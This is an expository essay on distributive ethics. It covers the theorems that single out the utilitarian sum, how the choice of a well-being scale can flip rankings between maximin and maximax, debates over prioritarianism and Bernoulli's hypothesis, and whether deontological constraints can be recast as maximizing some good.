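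Adding continuity eliminates leximin and leximax and settles the ties, which leaves only the sum. *A Theorem on Utilitarianism* (Maskin, 1978) proves this directly. Continuity and separability imply that the rule adds up some function of each person's level, such as the level itself or its square root. Anonymity makes the function the same for everyone. Because the zero and unit are arbitrary, the function must be a straight line, so equal gains count equally however well off the recipient is.

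This is a better argument for the sum than the one that ignores levels, because the observer can know who is worse off and the sum still follows. Its weak point is the assumption that no level of well-being is special. Maskin notes Sen's suggestion that there may be a level below which "misery dominates". If that level is zero, (0, 9) and (100, 109) are different situations, because someone in the first is on the edge of misery and nobody in the second is near it. A prioritarian can then judge the two cases differently without contradiction, and the theorem does not rule out her view.

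### Why no theorem picks the right rule

In the 1977 comparison, the sum and leximin satisfy the same axioms except for the one about information. D'Aspremont and Gevers argue that once we allow comparisons between people at all, comparisons of gains are no easier or harder to obtain than comparisons of levels, and it is natural to assume that both are available. They therefore resist the conclusion that we should be utilitarians if we can compare only gains and follow leximin if we can compare only levels. Maskin calls the assumption that only gains are comparable "somewhat arbitrary". For example, a doctor who can tell that an operation would do more for Ann than a painkiller would do for Bob will usually have some idea which of them is worse off.

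A utilitarian could reply that we can compare levels but ought to ignore them. Sen and Williams describe moral principles this way, as requirements to exclude certain kinds of information from moral judgments. But the assumption about arbitrary zeros then changes from a modest claim about what we can know into the claim that it makes no difference how badly off someone is. Egalitarians deny this, so a proof that begins with it gives them no reason to change their minds. Similarly, a utilitarian who would not take 10 from Bob to give Ann 1 already rejects Hammond's equity condition, so a proof that relies on it will not persuade them.

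The theorems show that only the sum gives a ranking that is complete, transitive, anonymous, continuous and separable, satisfies strong Pareto, and depends on neither a special level of well-being nor the size of the unit. Anyone who wants all these properties has to accept the sum, whatever they feel about the utility monster. Critics can use this list to identify which conditions they reject. Prioritarians need a meaningful zero or unit, people who weight by rank give up separability, and followers of leximin give up continuity.

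The axioms on these lists are not the only reasonable ones. In *Rawls versus Bentham*, Sen proved that the sum can violate one axiom about equity, that maximin can violate two axioms about transfers between people, and that some other rules satisfy all three. In their survey, d'Aspremont and Gevers suggest that the sum and leximin may have the most attractive sets of properties, but they consider the standard objections to each serious. Among rules that avoid both sets of objections, they think weighting by rank relies least on comparisons between people.

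All these results take the numbers as given. Once an observer has chosen a rule and a set of numbers, a computer could calculate the best option. Deciding in advance which numbers make one person's well-being comparable with another's is, in d'Aspremont and Gevers's words, "probably the least consensual element" of the approach.

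## Whether the sum means anything until well-being has a scale

The theorems that single out the sum start from a number for each person's well-being. Someone has to choose the scale for these numbers, and the distribution with the largest sum can depend on that choice.

Suppose everyone ranks the lives in A (10, 10, 10), B (4, 20, 21) and C (1, 3, 38) in the same order, from 38 as the best down to 1 as the worst, whoever is living them. People disagree only about how far apart the lives are. One person accepts the numbers as they stand. Another thinks the differences between very good lives are larger than these numbers make them, and squares every number. A third thinks the differences between bad lives are larger, and replaces each number u with −1/u. Both changes preserve the order, because u² and −1/u increase with u when u is positive.

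| Number added up | A | B | C | Largest sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 30 | 45 | 42 | B |
| u² | 300 | 857 | 1,454 | C |
| −1/u | −0.300 | −0.348 | −1.360 | A |

In the move from B to C, person 3 gains 1,003 units on the squared scale by rising from 21 to 38, while the other two lose 406 between them. On the −1/u scale, person 1 gains 0.150 by rising from 4 to 10, while the other two lose only 0.102 between them by coming down to 10. Although both scales are used to add up well-being with everyone counted equally, the squared scale ranks the distributions C, B, A, as maximax does, and the −1/u scale ranks them A, B, C, as maximin does.

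Arrow explains why economists doubted that anyone could find out which numbers correctly measure a person's well-being. A person's choices between riskless outcomes show which outcome she prefers, but any numbers that rank the outcomes in the same order fit those choices equally well. This problem arises even for one person, before anyone tries to compare Ann's well-being with Bob's.

### How a sum can approach maximin or maximax

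In 1973 Arrow considered the functions −u^(−a), where a can be any positive number. With a = 1 this is −1/u, and a larger a makes differences near the bottom count for more. The sum of these functions gives the same ranking as

W = (u1^(−a) + u2^(−a) + ... + un^(−a))^(−1/a)

because W rises whenever the sum does. Let m be the lowest level in the distribution. Taking m outside the brackets gives

W = m × [(m/u1)^a + (m/u2)^a + ... + (m/un)^a]^(−1/a)

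No term in the square brackets is more than 1, and the worst-off person's term is exactly 1, so their sum is between 1 and n. W therefore lies between m × n^(−1/a) and m. As a grows, n^(−1/a) approaches 1, and W approaches m, the number that maximin uses.

The same method works for the highest level, M. Consider the sum of the powers u^p, raised to the power 1/p. Factoring out M shows that this quantity lies between M and M × n^(1/p), so it approaches M as p grows.

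| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| W with a = 1 | 3.33 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| W with a = 10 | 8.96 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| Lowest level | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Powers with p = 2 | 17.3 | 29.3 | 38.1 |
| Powers with p = 10 | 11.2 | 22.0 | 38.0 |
| Highest level | 10 | 21 | 38 |

However large a is, the sum never gives the worst-off person absolute priority. Under leximin, raising one person from 4 to 4.1 is an improvement even if it pushes a million others down from 6 to 5. This change lowers the sum of −u^(−a) when a is 50 and raises it when a is 70, but if it pushed ten million others down, it would lower the sum at a = 70 too. The sum also breaks ties as leximin does, ranking (4, 20, 21) above (4, 5, 6) for every a, although the two scores approach the same number as a grows.

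Arrow used this result to bring Rawls and Harsanyi closer together. Any of the functions −u^(−a) could be the VNM utility of Harsanyi's impartial observer, with higher values of a representing greater aversion to risk. Maximin is then the limiting case of average utilitarianism for extremely cautious observers, and maximax for extremely reckless ones. If utilitarians may apply any increasing function before they add, they can come as close as they like to either rule.

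### Prioritarians and elitists

Prioritarians accept one scale of well-being but apply a function to each person's level before adding. In a 1991 lecture, Derek Parfit put numbers on Nagel's choice between the city and the suburb. In the city, the healthy child would be at 20 and the disabled child at 10. In the suburb, they would be at 25 and 9. A utilitarian chooses the suburb because its total is 34, compared with 30 for the city. Parfit suggested that someone might choose the city because benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are, and he called this the priority view.

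The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines prioritarianism by the formula

W = g(u1) + g(u2) + ... + g(un)

where g always rises but rises more slowly as well-being increases. Prioritarians can disagree about g. The square root gives 8.00 for the suburb and 7.63 for the city, so a prioritarian who uses it agrees with the utilitarian. The function −1/u gives −0.1511 for the suburb and −0.1500 for the city, so it narrowly favors the city. Someone who uses a function that rises faster and faster, such as the square, gives extra weight to the gains of people who are already well off. We can call this person an elitist.

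Parfit used an analogy to distinguish prioritarianism from a belief in equality. People find it harder to breathe at high altitudes, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, a prioritarian gives more weight to a benefit for Ann because her life is going badly, whether or not Bob's is going better. Parfit thought this protected prioritarians from what he called the leveling down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, because it would leave them no better off than the blind, whereas a prioritarian would see it only as a loss.

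Broome, in *Lessons from economics*, denies that prioritarians escape the objection, because one can also write their ranking as total well-being minus a penalty for inequality. A prioritarian who adds up square roots thinks (4, 16) as good as (9, 9), since 2 + 4 = 3 + 3. She ranks (4, 16) as if she had subtracted 2 from its total of 20. Lowering the second person to 4 would remove this penalty, so she too must count the change as better in one respect. She can answer that the penalty is only a by-product of the arithmetic and plays no part in her reasons. But then she and a moderate egalitarian may agree about every distribution and differ only in how they explain their rankings.

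A similar difficulty arises between prioritarians and utilitarians. Suppose a prioritarian thinks the true levels of well-being in A, B and C are the squares of the original numbers: (100, 100, 100), (16, 400, 441) and (1, 9, 1,444). She takes the square root of each level before adding, and gets 30, 45 and 42. A utilitarian who accepts the original numbers themselves gets the same totals. They would agree about every other distribution as well, and disagree only about how much better some lives are than others.

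The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard prioritarian reply, which is that we should first decide how to measure well-being, on grounds that have nothing to do with distribution, and then ask whether to add up the results directly or apply g first. Nobody should rig the scale to make a moral ranking come out as a sum. Utilitarianism and prioritarianism differ on any scale established this way. This is a good reply if we can establish such a scale.

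### Sen, Weymark and Harsanyi

Harsanyi thought von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility provided a scale for well-being. Ann's choices between certain outcomes only show how she ranks them, but her choices between gambles also show how far apart they are, which puts an apple at 0.6 on her scale.

Arrow objected to this in 1951, before Harsanyi published his theorems. As Broome recounts, Arrow pointed out that we could square all of Ann's numbers, so that the apple was 0.36, and describe her as maximizing the expected square root of her utility. We would predict exactly the same choices. The VNM scale gives the simplest description of how she gambles, but Arrow saw no reason why this should matter for welfare. If it did, the distribution of income would be "governed by the tastes of individuals for gambling". By 1973 Arrow had partly changed his mind, because an observer who might be anyone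 does face a gamble, and VNM utility is the right way to evaluate it.

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, used this point to dispute Harsanyi's claim to have defended utilitarianism. His theorems show that the best state of affairs has the largest suitably weighted sum of VNM utilities, whereas utilitarians say it has the largest sum of well-being. Suppose the numbers in A, B and C are VNM utilities and people's true levels of well-being are the squares of those numbers. People would then be cautious about risks to their own well-being, which would not be strange. B would be best on Harsanyi's premises, but C would have the most well-being, so his theorems would refute utilitarianism.

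In the exchange that followed, which Greaves quotes, Sen agreed that overall welfare must be a sum of what he called V-values, meaning VNM utilities, but said that people who discuss welfare need not be talking about V-values. Harsanyi answered that Sen was proposing to choose policies exactly as a utilitarian would, by adding up VNM utilities, while refusing to call them measures of welfare. He called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" and couldn't see what anyone would gain from it.

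In the same 1976 paper as his remarks about V-values, Sen imagines a conversation in which a character resembling Harsanyi asks what welfare numbers could stand for if they are not VNM numbers. The other character answers that they reflect his own views about how well off people are and how large the gaps between them are. The Harsanyi character objects that he can't relate such numbers to anyone's observed behavior. The other agrees, but adds that nobody can observe choices between being one person and being another either, so Harsanyi also relies on introspection when he compares people. This is a fair point about comparisons between Ann and Bob, but it is less effective against Harsanyi's scale for Ann alone, because we can observe her choices between gambles.

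### Bernoulli's hypothesis

Harsanyi needed to assume that VNM utility measures how good things are for a person. Broome calls this assumption "Bernoulli's hypothesis". Daniel Bernoulli, who published an early theory of expected utility in 1738, showed that a rational person may prefer $100 for certain to an even chance of $200 or nothing, because the second hundred dollars may do less for her than the first. But he seems to have assumed that an even chance of two units of benefit or none is exactly as good as one unit for certain. Broome doesn't find this obvious. If a day's goodness depends only on how many hours someone spends thinking about philosophy, one hour for certain may well be better for her than an even chance of two hours or none.

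Harsanyi defended the assumption by saying that VNM utilities express how much importance people attach to their various needs and interests. Broome thinks the word "utility" misled Harsanyi. Economists use it both for well-being and for numbers that represent someone's preferences, and the definition of those numbers doesn't guarantee that they measure well-being.

Broome gives a better argument for Harsanyi. It starts from the idea that one amount of well-being is larger than another if it counts for more when we weigh the two against each other. Suppose that a banana is better for Ann than an apple, an apple is better for her than a coconut, and an apple for certain is better for her than an even chance of a banana or a coconut. If she takes the gamble instead of the apple, she is as likely to gain by getting a banana as to lose by getting a coconut. Since the gamble is worse for her,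 the possible loss counts for more than the possible gain. We might conclude that the drop from an apple to a coconut is larger than the rise from an apple to a banana, as Ann's VNM utilities also imply.

On its own this is weak, since the gamble might be worse merely because risk is bad for her. Harsanyi's theorem strengthens it. A prioritarian who adds up square roots thinks (4, 16) is as good as (9, 9). If she also accepts Harsanyi's premises, she has to say that an even chance of 4 or 16 is exactly as good for Ann as 9 for certain. The average of 4 and 16 is 10, so the penalty for inequality between two people is one unit, and so is the penalty for risk to one person. Broome finds it remarkable that these penalties must always match, since inequality can be unfair to someone, while a risk that Ann takes with her own life is not. One explanation is that we chose the wrong numbers for well-being.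 If square roots determine how gains and losses count both within one life and between lives, it is natural to say that the square roots were the amounts of well-being all along. There is then no penalty of either kind, and the prioritarian is a utilitarian.

In 1991 Broome concluded that the priority view was false more or less as a matter of meaning. According to McCarthy's *The Priority View*, by 2004 Broome had retreated to recommending Bernoulli's hypothesis as a useful way to settle a question that language leaves open. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome says that prioritarians may reject the hypothesis, but that they must then give another account of what a quantity of well-being is.

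A prioritarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises and rejects Bernoulli's hypothesis also has to accept Arrow's early complaint. How much priority she gives to the worse-off depends on how bad it is for people to have their well-being put at risk. If risk were good for people, so that an even chance of a well-being of 4 or 16 was better for Ann than 10 for certain, the prioritarian would have to favor the better-off. The effect of risk on people is an odd basis for concern about those whose lives are going badly.

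### Whether "well-being" ever had a precise meaning

Greaves suggests that Sen and Harsanyi talked past each other because they had different standards for when a word has a definite meaning. An operationalist thinks that a concept has definite content only if some procedure for measuring it determines when it applies. Choices between gambles provide such a procedure for VNM utility, so an operationalist who hears about some other quantity of well-being will not know what it is. Sen's appeal to introspection fits the primitivist view that we can grasp a concept directly and recognize when it applies, without defining it in other terms.

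Greaves rejects both standards. Operationalism is too strict, because "mass" and "force" are meaningful even though physicists cannot measure mass without relying on concepts such as force, or force without relying on mass. Primitivism is too lax. Someone who asks whether the prime minister's house is "blorg", a word nobody has used before, has not asked a real question, even if he insists that he can tell by introspection.

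Most words that lack a precise meaning are more useful than "blorg". Greaves imagines movers carrying cubic packages through doorways. One asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. The movers all know which packages are bigger, but "twice as big" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume. If the smaller package is 1 meter wide, the larger one could be 2, 1.41 or 1.26 meters wide. Until they choose a meaning, the question has no answer. Similarly, physicists before Einstein used "mass" for what later turned out to be two different quantities, and their usage didn't determine which one they meant.

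She thinks "well-being" was probably like this before the 1940s. People agreed about which lives were better, and they sometimes compared how much better. Everyone knew that a hundred dollars helps a person more when hungry than when comfortable. But such remarks are compatible with several scales. If some of these scales match VNM utility and others do not, the early utilitarians had no single precise doctrine to prove or refute.

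On this account, Harsanyi was entitled to choose the VNM scale, just as a physicist can stipulate that "mass" means rest mass. His choice made the doctrine more precise without contradicting anything that earlier utilitarians had definitely said. His theorems support the precise version, if their premises are true. Greaves faults him only for not explaining what he was doing. In her view, Sen and Weymark's demand for a proof that VNM utility is well-being has no definite content, because there was no definite quantity for VNM utility to match.

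She allows that "well-being" may have meant a VNM scale all along. She finds it least plausible that it always meant some other definite scale. When a word has several possible meanings, we usually favor one that makes most of what people said reasonable and that picks out something natural rather than arbitrary. VNM utility does well on the first criterion because it reflects how much difference a change makes to how good someone's prospects are. Other scales do badly on the second, since there is no reason to choose, for example, the square of VNM utility over the cube.

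Greaves's thesis makes early utilitarianism imprecise but not empty. Suppose usage left open every scale between the square roots of the numbers in A, B and C and the numbers themselves. The square roots add to 9.49 for A, 11.05 for B and 8.90 for C. B has the largest sum on both scales and on every power in between, so a utilitarian could say that B is best. She could not say whether C is better than A, because C has the larger sum on the original scale and A has the larger sum on the square roots. How much content the doctrine had therefore depends on how widely the acceptable scales differ.

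### Other ways to measure well-being

Anyone who rejects the VNM scale needs a different one. Greaves knows of three proposals that do not rely on VNM utility.

One way to give well-being a scale is to count steps between states. This could work if well-being is happiness and only a limited number of distinct levels of happiness lie between any two states. The step resembles the unit that Ng took from Edgeworth. Greaves doubts that the count would track what matters. If there were many steps between two joyful states and very few between mild discomfort and agony, we wouldn't conclude that the first difference was larger.

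Neuroscience might also supply a scale. If happiness depended on the firing rate of certain neurons or the concentration of a hormone, we could use that quantity. Nobody yet knows whether happiness has such a simple basis. Even if it does, doubling the firing rate need not make someone's life twice as good.

The remaining proposal works for other theories of well-being too. Suppose a life's goodness depends on health, education, housing and food, and that the value of each is independent of the others. Fleming's method for counting gains for different people would then let us count gains in different parts of one life, which would fix a scale. But the parts of a life are rarely independent. A good education, for example, may be worth more to someone healthy enough to use it.

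McCarthy discusses a scale based on judgments about differences. Someone may say that she prefers $1 to nothing more strongly than she prefers $11 to $10. If her judgments of this kind are consistent enough, they determine the distances between outcomes without any mention of risk. McCarthy calls this scale a natural measure, and cites experiments from 1988 and 2000 in which people's natural measures did not match their VNM utilities. This supports Sen's view, since it suggests that people have another idea of how far apart outcomes are. It also leaves two candidate scales and no obvious way to choose between them.

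In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) examines two attempts to defend Harsanyi against Sen. He accepts that one, by Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he thinks it gives no compelling moral reason to use VNM utility to measure the sizes of gains and losses. The other, also by Broome, relies on judgments about strength of preference as well as expected utility theory, and Harsanyi had hoped to do without that kind of information.

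### When only one person is affected

A prioritarian can accept the VNM scale and still disagree with utilitarians, but the disagreement then extends to cases involving only one person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a 2009 argument by Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve. In it, Anandi is equally likely to develop a severe or a slight impairment and has to choose a treatment before she knows which.

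| Treatment | Well-being if severe | Well-being if slight | Expected well-being | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the severe impairment | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.32 |
| For the slight impairment | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 2.29 |

On the VNM scale, treatment for the slight impairment is better for Anandi. A prioritarian who maximizes the expected total of square roots must instead recommend treatment for the severe one. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that nobody else's claims compete with Anandi's, so there is no reason to choose what is worse for her. If one person were certain to have the severe impairment and another the slight one, the worse-off person would have a claim against the other. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this difference matters morally and that the prioritarian formula leaves it out.

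The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that the two kinds of judgment can conflict. As Broome describes his view, we weigh possible gains and losses one way to find out what is better for Anandi and another way to find out what is better overall. Rabinowicz therefore gives up the principle that a prospect is better overall whenever it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

McCarthy thinks this makes "better for a person" hard to understand. If Anandi is the only person affected, it is strange to say that one treatment is better for her but that choosing it would make things worse. The best defense he can find for the prioritarian draws on Rawls's point about the separateness of persons. When we judge in advance what is good for Anandi, a chance of reaching 10 can compensate her for the risk of ending up at 2. But if she ends up at 2, having had a chance of reaching 10 doesn't improve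 her life. McCarthy doubts this defense is enough. We may describe a gamble as good for her by saying that the chance compensates for the risk, but it doesn't follow that compensation is what makes it good.

A prioritarian could avoid the conflict by applying the square root to each person's expected well-being and then adding. This version recommends the treatment that is better for Anandi but has trouble with cases involving two people. Suppose Carlie and Dave can have 50 each, or can toss a coin that leaves the winner at 80 and the loser at 20. Each has an expected well-being of 50 either way, so this version treats the options as equally good. But any prioritarian thinks (50, 50) is better than both (80, 20) and (20, 80), and the toss is certain to produce one of those. If the safe option gave them 49.9 each, this version would favor the toss, even though both possible results of the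 toss are worse than the safe option.

The prioritarian can also reject Bernoulli's hypothesis and say that Anandi's well-being differs from her VNM utility. If her VNM utility is the square root of her well-being, treatment for the severe impairment is better for her, and the prioritarian recommendation no longer conflicts with her interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this removes the utilitarian's advantage in cases of risk. But the prioritarian is now adding up VNM utilities, as Harsanyi did, so the prioritarian's recommendations are the same as Harsanyi's despite a different account of how well off people are.

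McCarthy concludes that we should reject prioritarianism because it is needlessly complicated. For every prioritarian ranking, there is a utilitarian one that orders all distributions and gambles the same way and connects them more simply to what is good for each person. He suspects that prioritarianism attracts people because they unconsciously use two scales. They judge distances between lives by a natural measure and are cautious about risks on that measure, so adding up VNM utilities looks to them like giving priority to the worse-off.

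His argument shows that prioritarians who accept Harsanyi's premises have no distinct advice to give, but it is weaker as an argument that their account is false. If people can judge that one difference in well-being is larger than another without thinking about gambles, a theory that is simpler because it omits those judgments is also less complete.

### What rescaling cannot do

If we leave the scale completely open, the sum cannot rank any two of A, B and C, because for each pair, one distribution has the higher sum under some increasing functions and the other has it under others. A distribution has the higher sum under every increasing function only when it is at least as high as the other at every position, from the worst-off person to the best-off, and higher at one or more. For example, (5, 21, 22) has a higher sum than B on any scale, but leximin and leximax also rank it above B.

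The sum still limits which verdicts can go together. The economist Gérard Debreu proved the main result, which Broome uses to describe prioritarianism. With at least three people, any continuous and separable ranking of distributions that satisfies strong Pareto is a sum of increasing functions, one for each person. If the ranking is also anonymous, the function is the same for everyone:

W = f(u1) + f(u2) + ... + f(un)

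The ranking fixes f except for its zero and unit, so every ranking of this kind has its own scale on which it is utilitarian. Conversely, if a ranking is a sum of this form, anyone whom a choice does not affect adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison, and that amount cancels out.

Rules that weight people by rank cannot be written as a sum of one function f of each person's well-being. Under the rule in the earlier example, raising Ann from 8 to 12 and lowering Bob from 20 to 13 was an improvement when Cat was at 4 but not when Cat was at 24. To write this rule as a sum, we would need f(12) + f(13) to be both more than f(8) + f(20), because of the first case, and less than it, because of the second, which is impossible.

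Whether this counts against the rule depends on what one thinks of separability. Parfit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, argued for separability with the kind of example in which Cat lived in ancient Egypt. Without separability, we would have to study Egyptology to decide whether to help Ann at Bob's expense. Larry Temkin rejects separability. He imagines space travelers who can steer an asteroid full of valuable minerals toward a planet. He thinks they should sacrifice more to do so if the planet's inhabitants are worse off than everyone else in the universe, and less if they are better off, even if the inhabitants' own well-being is the same in both cases.

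Maximin can't be written as a sum either, for the same reason as the rank-weighted rule. Whether it ranks moving Ann from 4 to 6 and Bob from 10 to 7 as an improvement also depends on Cat's level, so f(6) + f(7) would have to be both greater than f(4) + f(10) and equal to it. A sum can still come as close to maximin's ranking as we like.

Leximin is separable but not continuous, and Broome points out that no numerical score can represent it. Suppose one person is at some level x between 0 and 10 and another is at either 20 or 30. Leximin ranks (x, 30) above (x, 20), so there must be a gap between their scores. The gaps for different values of x cannot overlap, because any distribution with a higher x ranks above any with a lower one. Each gap contains a fraction, so we would need a different fraction for every real number between 0 and 10. Georg Cantor proved that there are more real numbers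 in that range than there are fractions.

The proof assumes that well-being can vary continuously. If it came in whole steps, a sum could rank distributions exactly as leximin does. For three people, summing −1/4^u, where u is each person's level, would work, because one person at level u subtracts more from the total than three people at level u + 1 or above subtract together. Being free to choose the function would then remove the difference between utilitarianism and leximin as well.

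Rescaling well-being also cannot turn it into a measure of excellence or of Rawls's primary goods. In the example of the town's budget, spending on music lessons instead of comfortable homes lowered everyone's well-being from 20 to 12 and raised everyone's excellence from 2 to 10. An increasing function of well-being must fall when well-being falls, so it cannot measure excellence. It cannot measure primary goods either, since Bob earned more than Ann and had a worse life. Rawls has a problem of scale too. Arrow gives the example of a person with hemophilia who needs treatment costing about $4,000 a year. If equal incomes do not make this person as well off as others, health has to go on the list of primary goods, and someone then has to decide how much money a given amount of health is worth.

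Deontological theories of distribution have even less to do with any sum of well-being. The three farmers' total is the same after the forged deed as after the fair trade, whatever function we apply to 4, 20 and 21.

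## Whether every rival can be rewritten as maximizing some good

Someone who thinks the farmers' outcome is worse after the forged deed than after the fair trade can count the forgery as a bad part of the outcome, and hold that people should bring about the best outcome available. Philosophers have tried to extend this approach to every deontological theory. They start with a theory's verdicts about which acts are right, then rank outcomes so that the right acts always have the best outcomes. They call this consequentializing the theory.

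Dreier (1993), in *Structures of normative theories*, recasts a theory as maximizing some good by building into an act's consequences whatever features of the act the theory treats as morally relevant. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, we count a broken promise as a bad consequence. This works only if the outcome of an act includes the act itself as well as its effects.

### One murder or two

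Many people think it is wrong to kill an innocent person even to save more lives. Suppose Franz can prevent two accidental deaths only by murdering someone. If fewer deaths are always better, he should do it. But a consequentialist can say that a murder is as bad as ten accidental deaths. Refusing then has the better outcome, because two accidental deaths are less bad than one murder.

This doesn't help when there are murders on both sides. In *Teleology, Agent-Relative Value, and 'Good'*, Schroeder (2007) imagines that Franz can stop Hans and Jens from each murdering someone only by committing a murder himself. However bad a murder is, two are worse than one, so a consequentialist who wants as few murders as possible has to say that Franz should kill. A deontologist who accepts a constraint against murder thinks he should refuse.

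We could count Franz's murders as worse than other people's. But then Hans and Jens should both commit murder if that would stop Franz, and the constraint applies to them as much as to him. No ranking shared by everyone can respect the constraint for both Franz and Hans if removing a murder always improves an outcome. Let F be the outcome in which only Franz murders someone, FJ the outcome in which Franz and Jens both do, and so on. Then:

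- F is better than FJ, because it has one murder fewer;
- FJ is better than H, because Hans must not murder to prevent two murders;
- H is better than HJ, because it has one murder fewer;
- HJ is better than F, because Franz must not murder to prevent two murders.

So F is better than itself, which is impossible. We could avoid this contradiction by saying that a murder committed to prevent other murders is worse than two ordinary ones, but then even an uninvolved bystander would have to regard two murders as a better outcome than one.

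Most consequentializers instead give each person a separate ranking. In Franz's ranking, a murder by Franz is worse than two by Hans and Jens, while in Hans's ranking, a murder by Hans is worse than two by the others. Sen suggested something similar in the early 1980s, when he asked why Desdemona's death should have the same moral value from the position of Othello, her husband and killer, as from anyone else's.

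Making the ranking depend on the person is not always enough. *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020) describes a case in which you have set a runaway trolley moving toward five people and can stop it only by pushing a large man into its path. If you push him, you will have murdered one person instead of five, but pushing him still seems wrong. To get this verdict, the ranking has to depend on the time as well as the person, so that one murder you commit now is worse than five deaths caused by what you did earlier.

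The table shows, for three cases, whether Franz should commit one murder. In the third case, two people will die because of traps he set yesterday.

| What makes an outcome better | To prevent two accidental deaths | To prevent two murders by others | To prevent two murders of his own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths | kill | kill | kill |
| Fewer deaths, with a murder counting as ten | refuse | kill | kill |
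| Fewer murders by Franz | refuse | refuse | kill |
| Fewer murders that Franz commits now | refuse | refuse | refuse |

Someone who thinks that Franz may commit one murder to prevent a million can count a murder he commits now as equal to a thousand murders by others. If they think he may never murder, they can instead rank every outcome in which he murders someone now below every outcome in which he does not.

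### Which theories resist

The general method is to rank the outcome of each act a theory permits above the outcomes of the alternatives it forbids. Douglas Portmore argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007) that this is possible for any plausible theory. James Dreier defends the same claim in *In Defense of Consequentializing* (2011).

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows what the claim leaves out if everyone has to use the same ranking. He assumes that the ranking is complete and transitive, that people choose from a finite number of options, and that an act is right if and only if no alternative has a better outcome. He then proves that a theory's verdicts fit such a ranking if and only if they satisfy three conditions:

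- agent neutrality: which outcomes it is right to choose from a given set does not depend on who is choosing;
- no moral dilemmas: at least one of the available acts is always right;
- dominance: if x is right and y is wrong when both are available, y is never right when x is available.

The constraint against murder violates agent neutrality. If Franz and Hans each face a choice between a murder by Franz and a murder by Hans, then under the constraint each should choose the murder the other would commit. The argument assumes that both could face a choice between the same two possible worlds. Brown admits that this is unrealistic, and that without this assumption agent neutrality might exclude nothing.

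A theory allows moral dilemmas if, for example, it absolutely forbids breaking promises and someone has made two promises that conflict. Whatever she does is wrong, but one of her options must have an outcome at least as good as the others, so maximizing the good would permit it. Dreier replies that theories with such dilemmas are implausible. The philosopher Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Every option then has a better alternative, so every option is wrong. This gives the right verdicts, but it is hard to understand a circular ranking as a ranking of how good outcomes are.

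Theories violate dominance when their verdicts about two options depend on what else is available. Suppose an act is right if it produces at least 80 percent as much well-being as the best alternative. If the options produce 80, 100 and 120, the act producing 100 is right but the act producing 80 is wrong, because 80 percent of 120 is 96. If an option producing 60 replaces the one producing 120, the act producing 80 becomes right. The option producing 100 is available both times, so under dominance the verdict on 80 cannot change.

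A view that Brown thinks might tempt economists fails in the same way. Someone who rejects all comparisons of well-being between people might permit any act unless another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose the options give Ann and Bob well-being of (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The third is wrong because Ann could have 2 without making Bob worse off, while the second is right. But without the first option, both others are right. Someone who accepts only the Pareto principle therefore cannot be maximizing a single, complete ranking of outcomes.

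Voorhoeve's limited aggregation is also hard to rewrite as maximizing some good. Its verdicts about the groups of one, three and twelve people form a cycle, so each rescue is wrong when a particular other rescue is the only alternative. When all three rescues are possible, either at least one is right, which violates dominance, or none is, and we face a dilemma.

Ordinary morality also lets people do less good than they could. Suppose you have two painkillers and need both to relieve your pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Most people think you may keep the pills or give them away. Portmore discusses a theory that permits both by using two rankings, one that gives your own well-being ten times the weight of anyone else's and another that leaves it out. An act is wrong only if some alternative is better on both rankings. Keeping the pills is best on the first, and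 giving them away is best on the second. Brown thinks this kind of theory violates dominance too.

Consequentializers can reply by giving up the assumption that everyone shares one ranking. Brown considers the idea that Franz and Hans still have the same goal, just as two runners both aim to win the race although each wants a different person to win. We would then rank situations from a first-person standpoint, such as being a murderer or being a bystander to two murders. He objects that a theory's verdicts cannot determine a unique ranking of this kind. What Franz and Hans should do does not depend on whether a murder by Franz is worse relative to Franz than a murder by Hans is relative to Hans. This counts against the phrase "the good", which suggests that there is exactly one thing to maximize, but it is only a small problem for someone who just wants a ranking for each person to act on.

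Nathan Howard (2022), in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, defends the first-person approach, which he calls de se consequentialism. He argues that it makes constraints compatible with agent-neutral consequentialism. He thinks constraints enter deontological theories the same way, because people following those theories are also meant to think of an outcome as one in which "I" kill someone. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, had also denied that deontologists need agent-relative principles.

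We can go further and let the ranking vary with the available options. With a separate ranking for every person, time and set of options, we can always put whatever a theory permits at the top. The instruction to choose the best outcome then excludes only dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. We also can't use the ranking to work out what is right, since we had to know what was right to construct it.

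### What "good relative to Franz" means

Schroeder accepts that relative rankings give the right verdicts about murder, but he asks what they rank. If "good relative to Franz" is only a name for whatever Franz should maximize, we could just as well call it "orange relative to Franz". A theory on which everyone should maximize what is orange relative to them would forbid the same murders, but nobody would find it attractive, so the original theory sounds better only because it uses the word "good".

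The phrase cannot mean "good for Franz", because morality sometimes requires people to make themselves worse off, for example by keeping a burdensome promise. It also cannot mean that Franz believes the outcome is good. If it did, and one murder really is less bad than two, Franz would be avoiding murder because of a mistaken belief.

Portmore and others reply that an outcome is better relative to Franz if it is fitting for him to prefer it. In *Neutral and Relative Value*, Cullity gives the example of my daughter and your son competing for a job. If my daughter gets it, it makes sense for me to think this is good and celebrate, and for you to think it is bad and be disappointed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* similarly explains the constraint by saying that people have a special responsibility for their own acts, so Franz should prefer two murders by others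 to one of his own.

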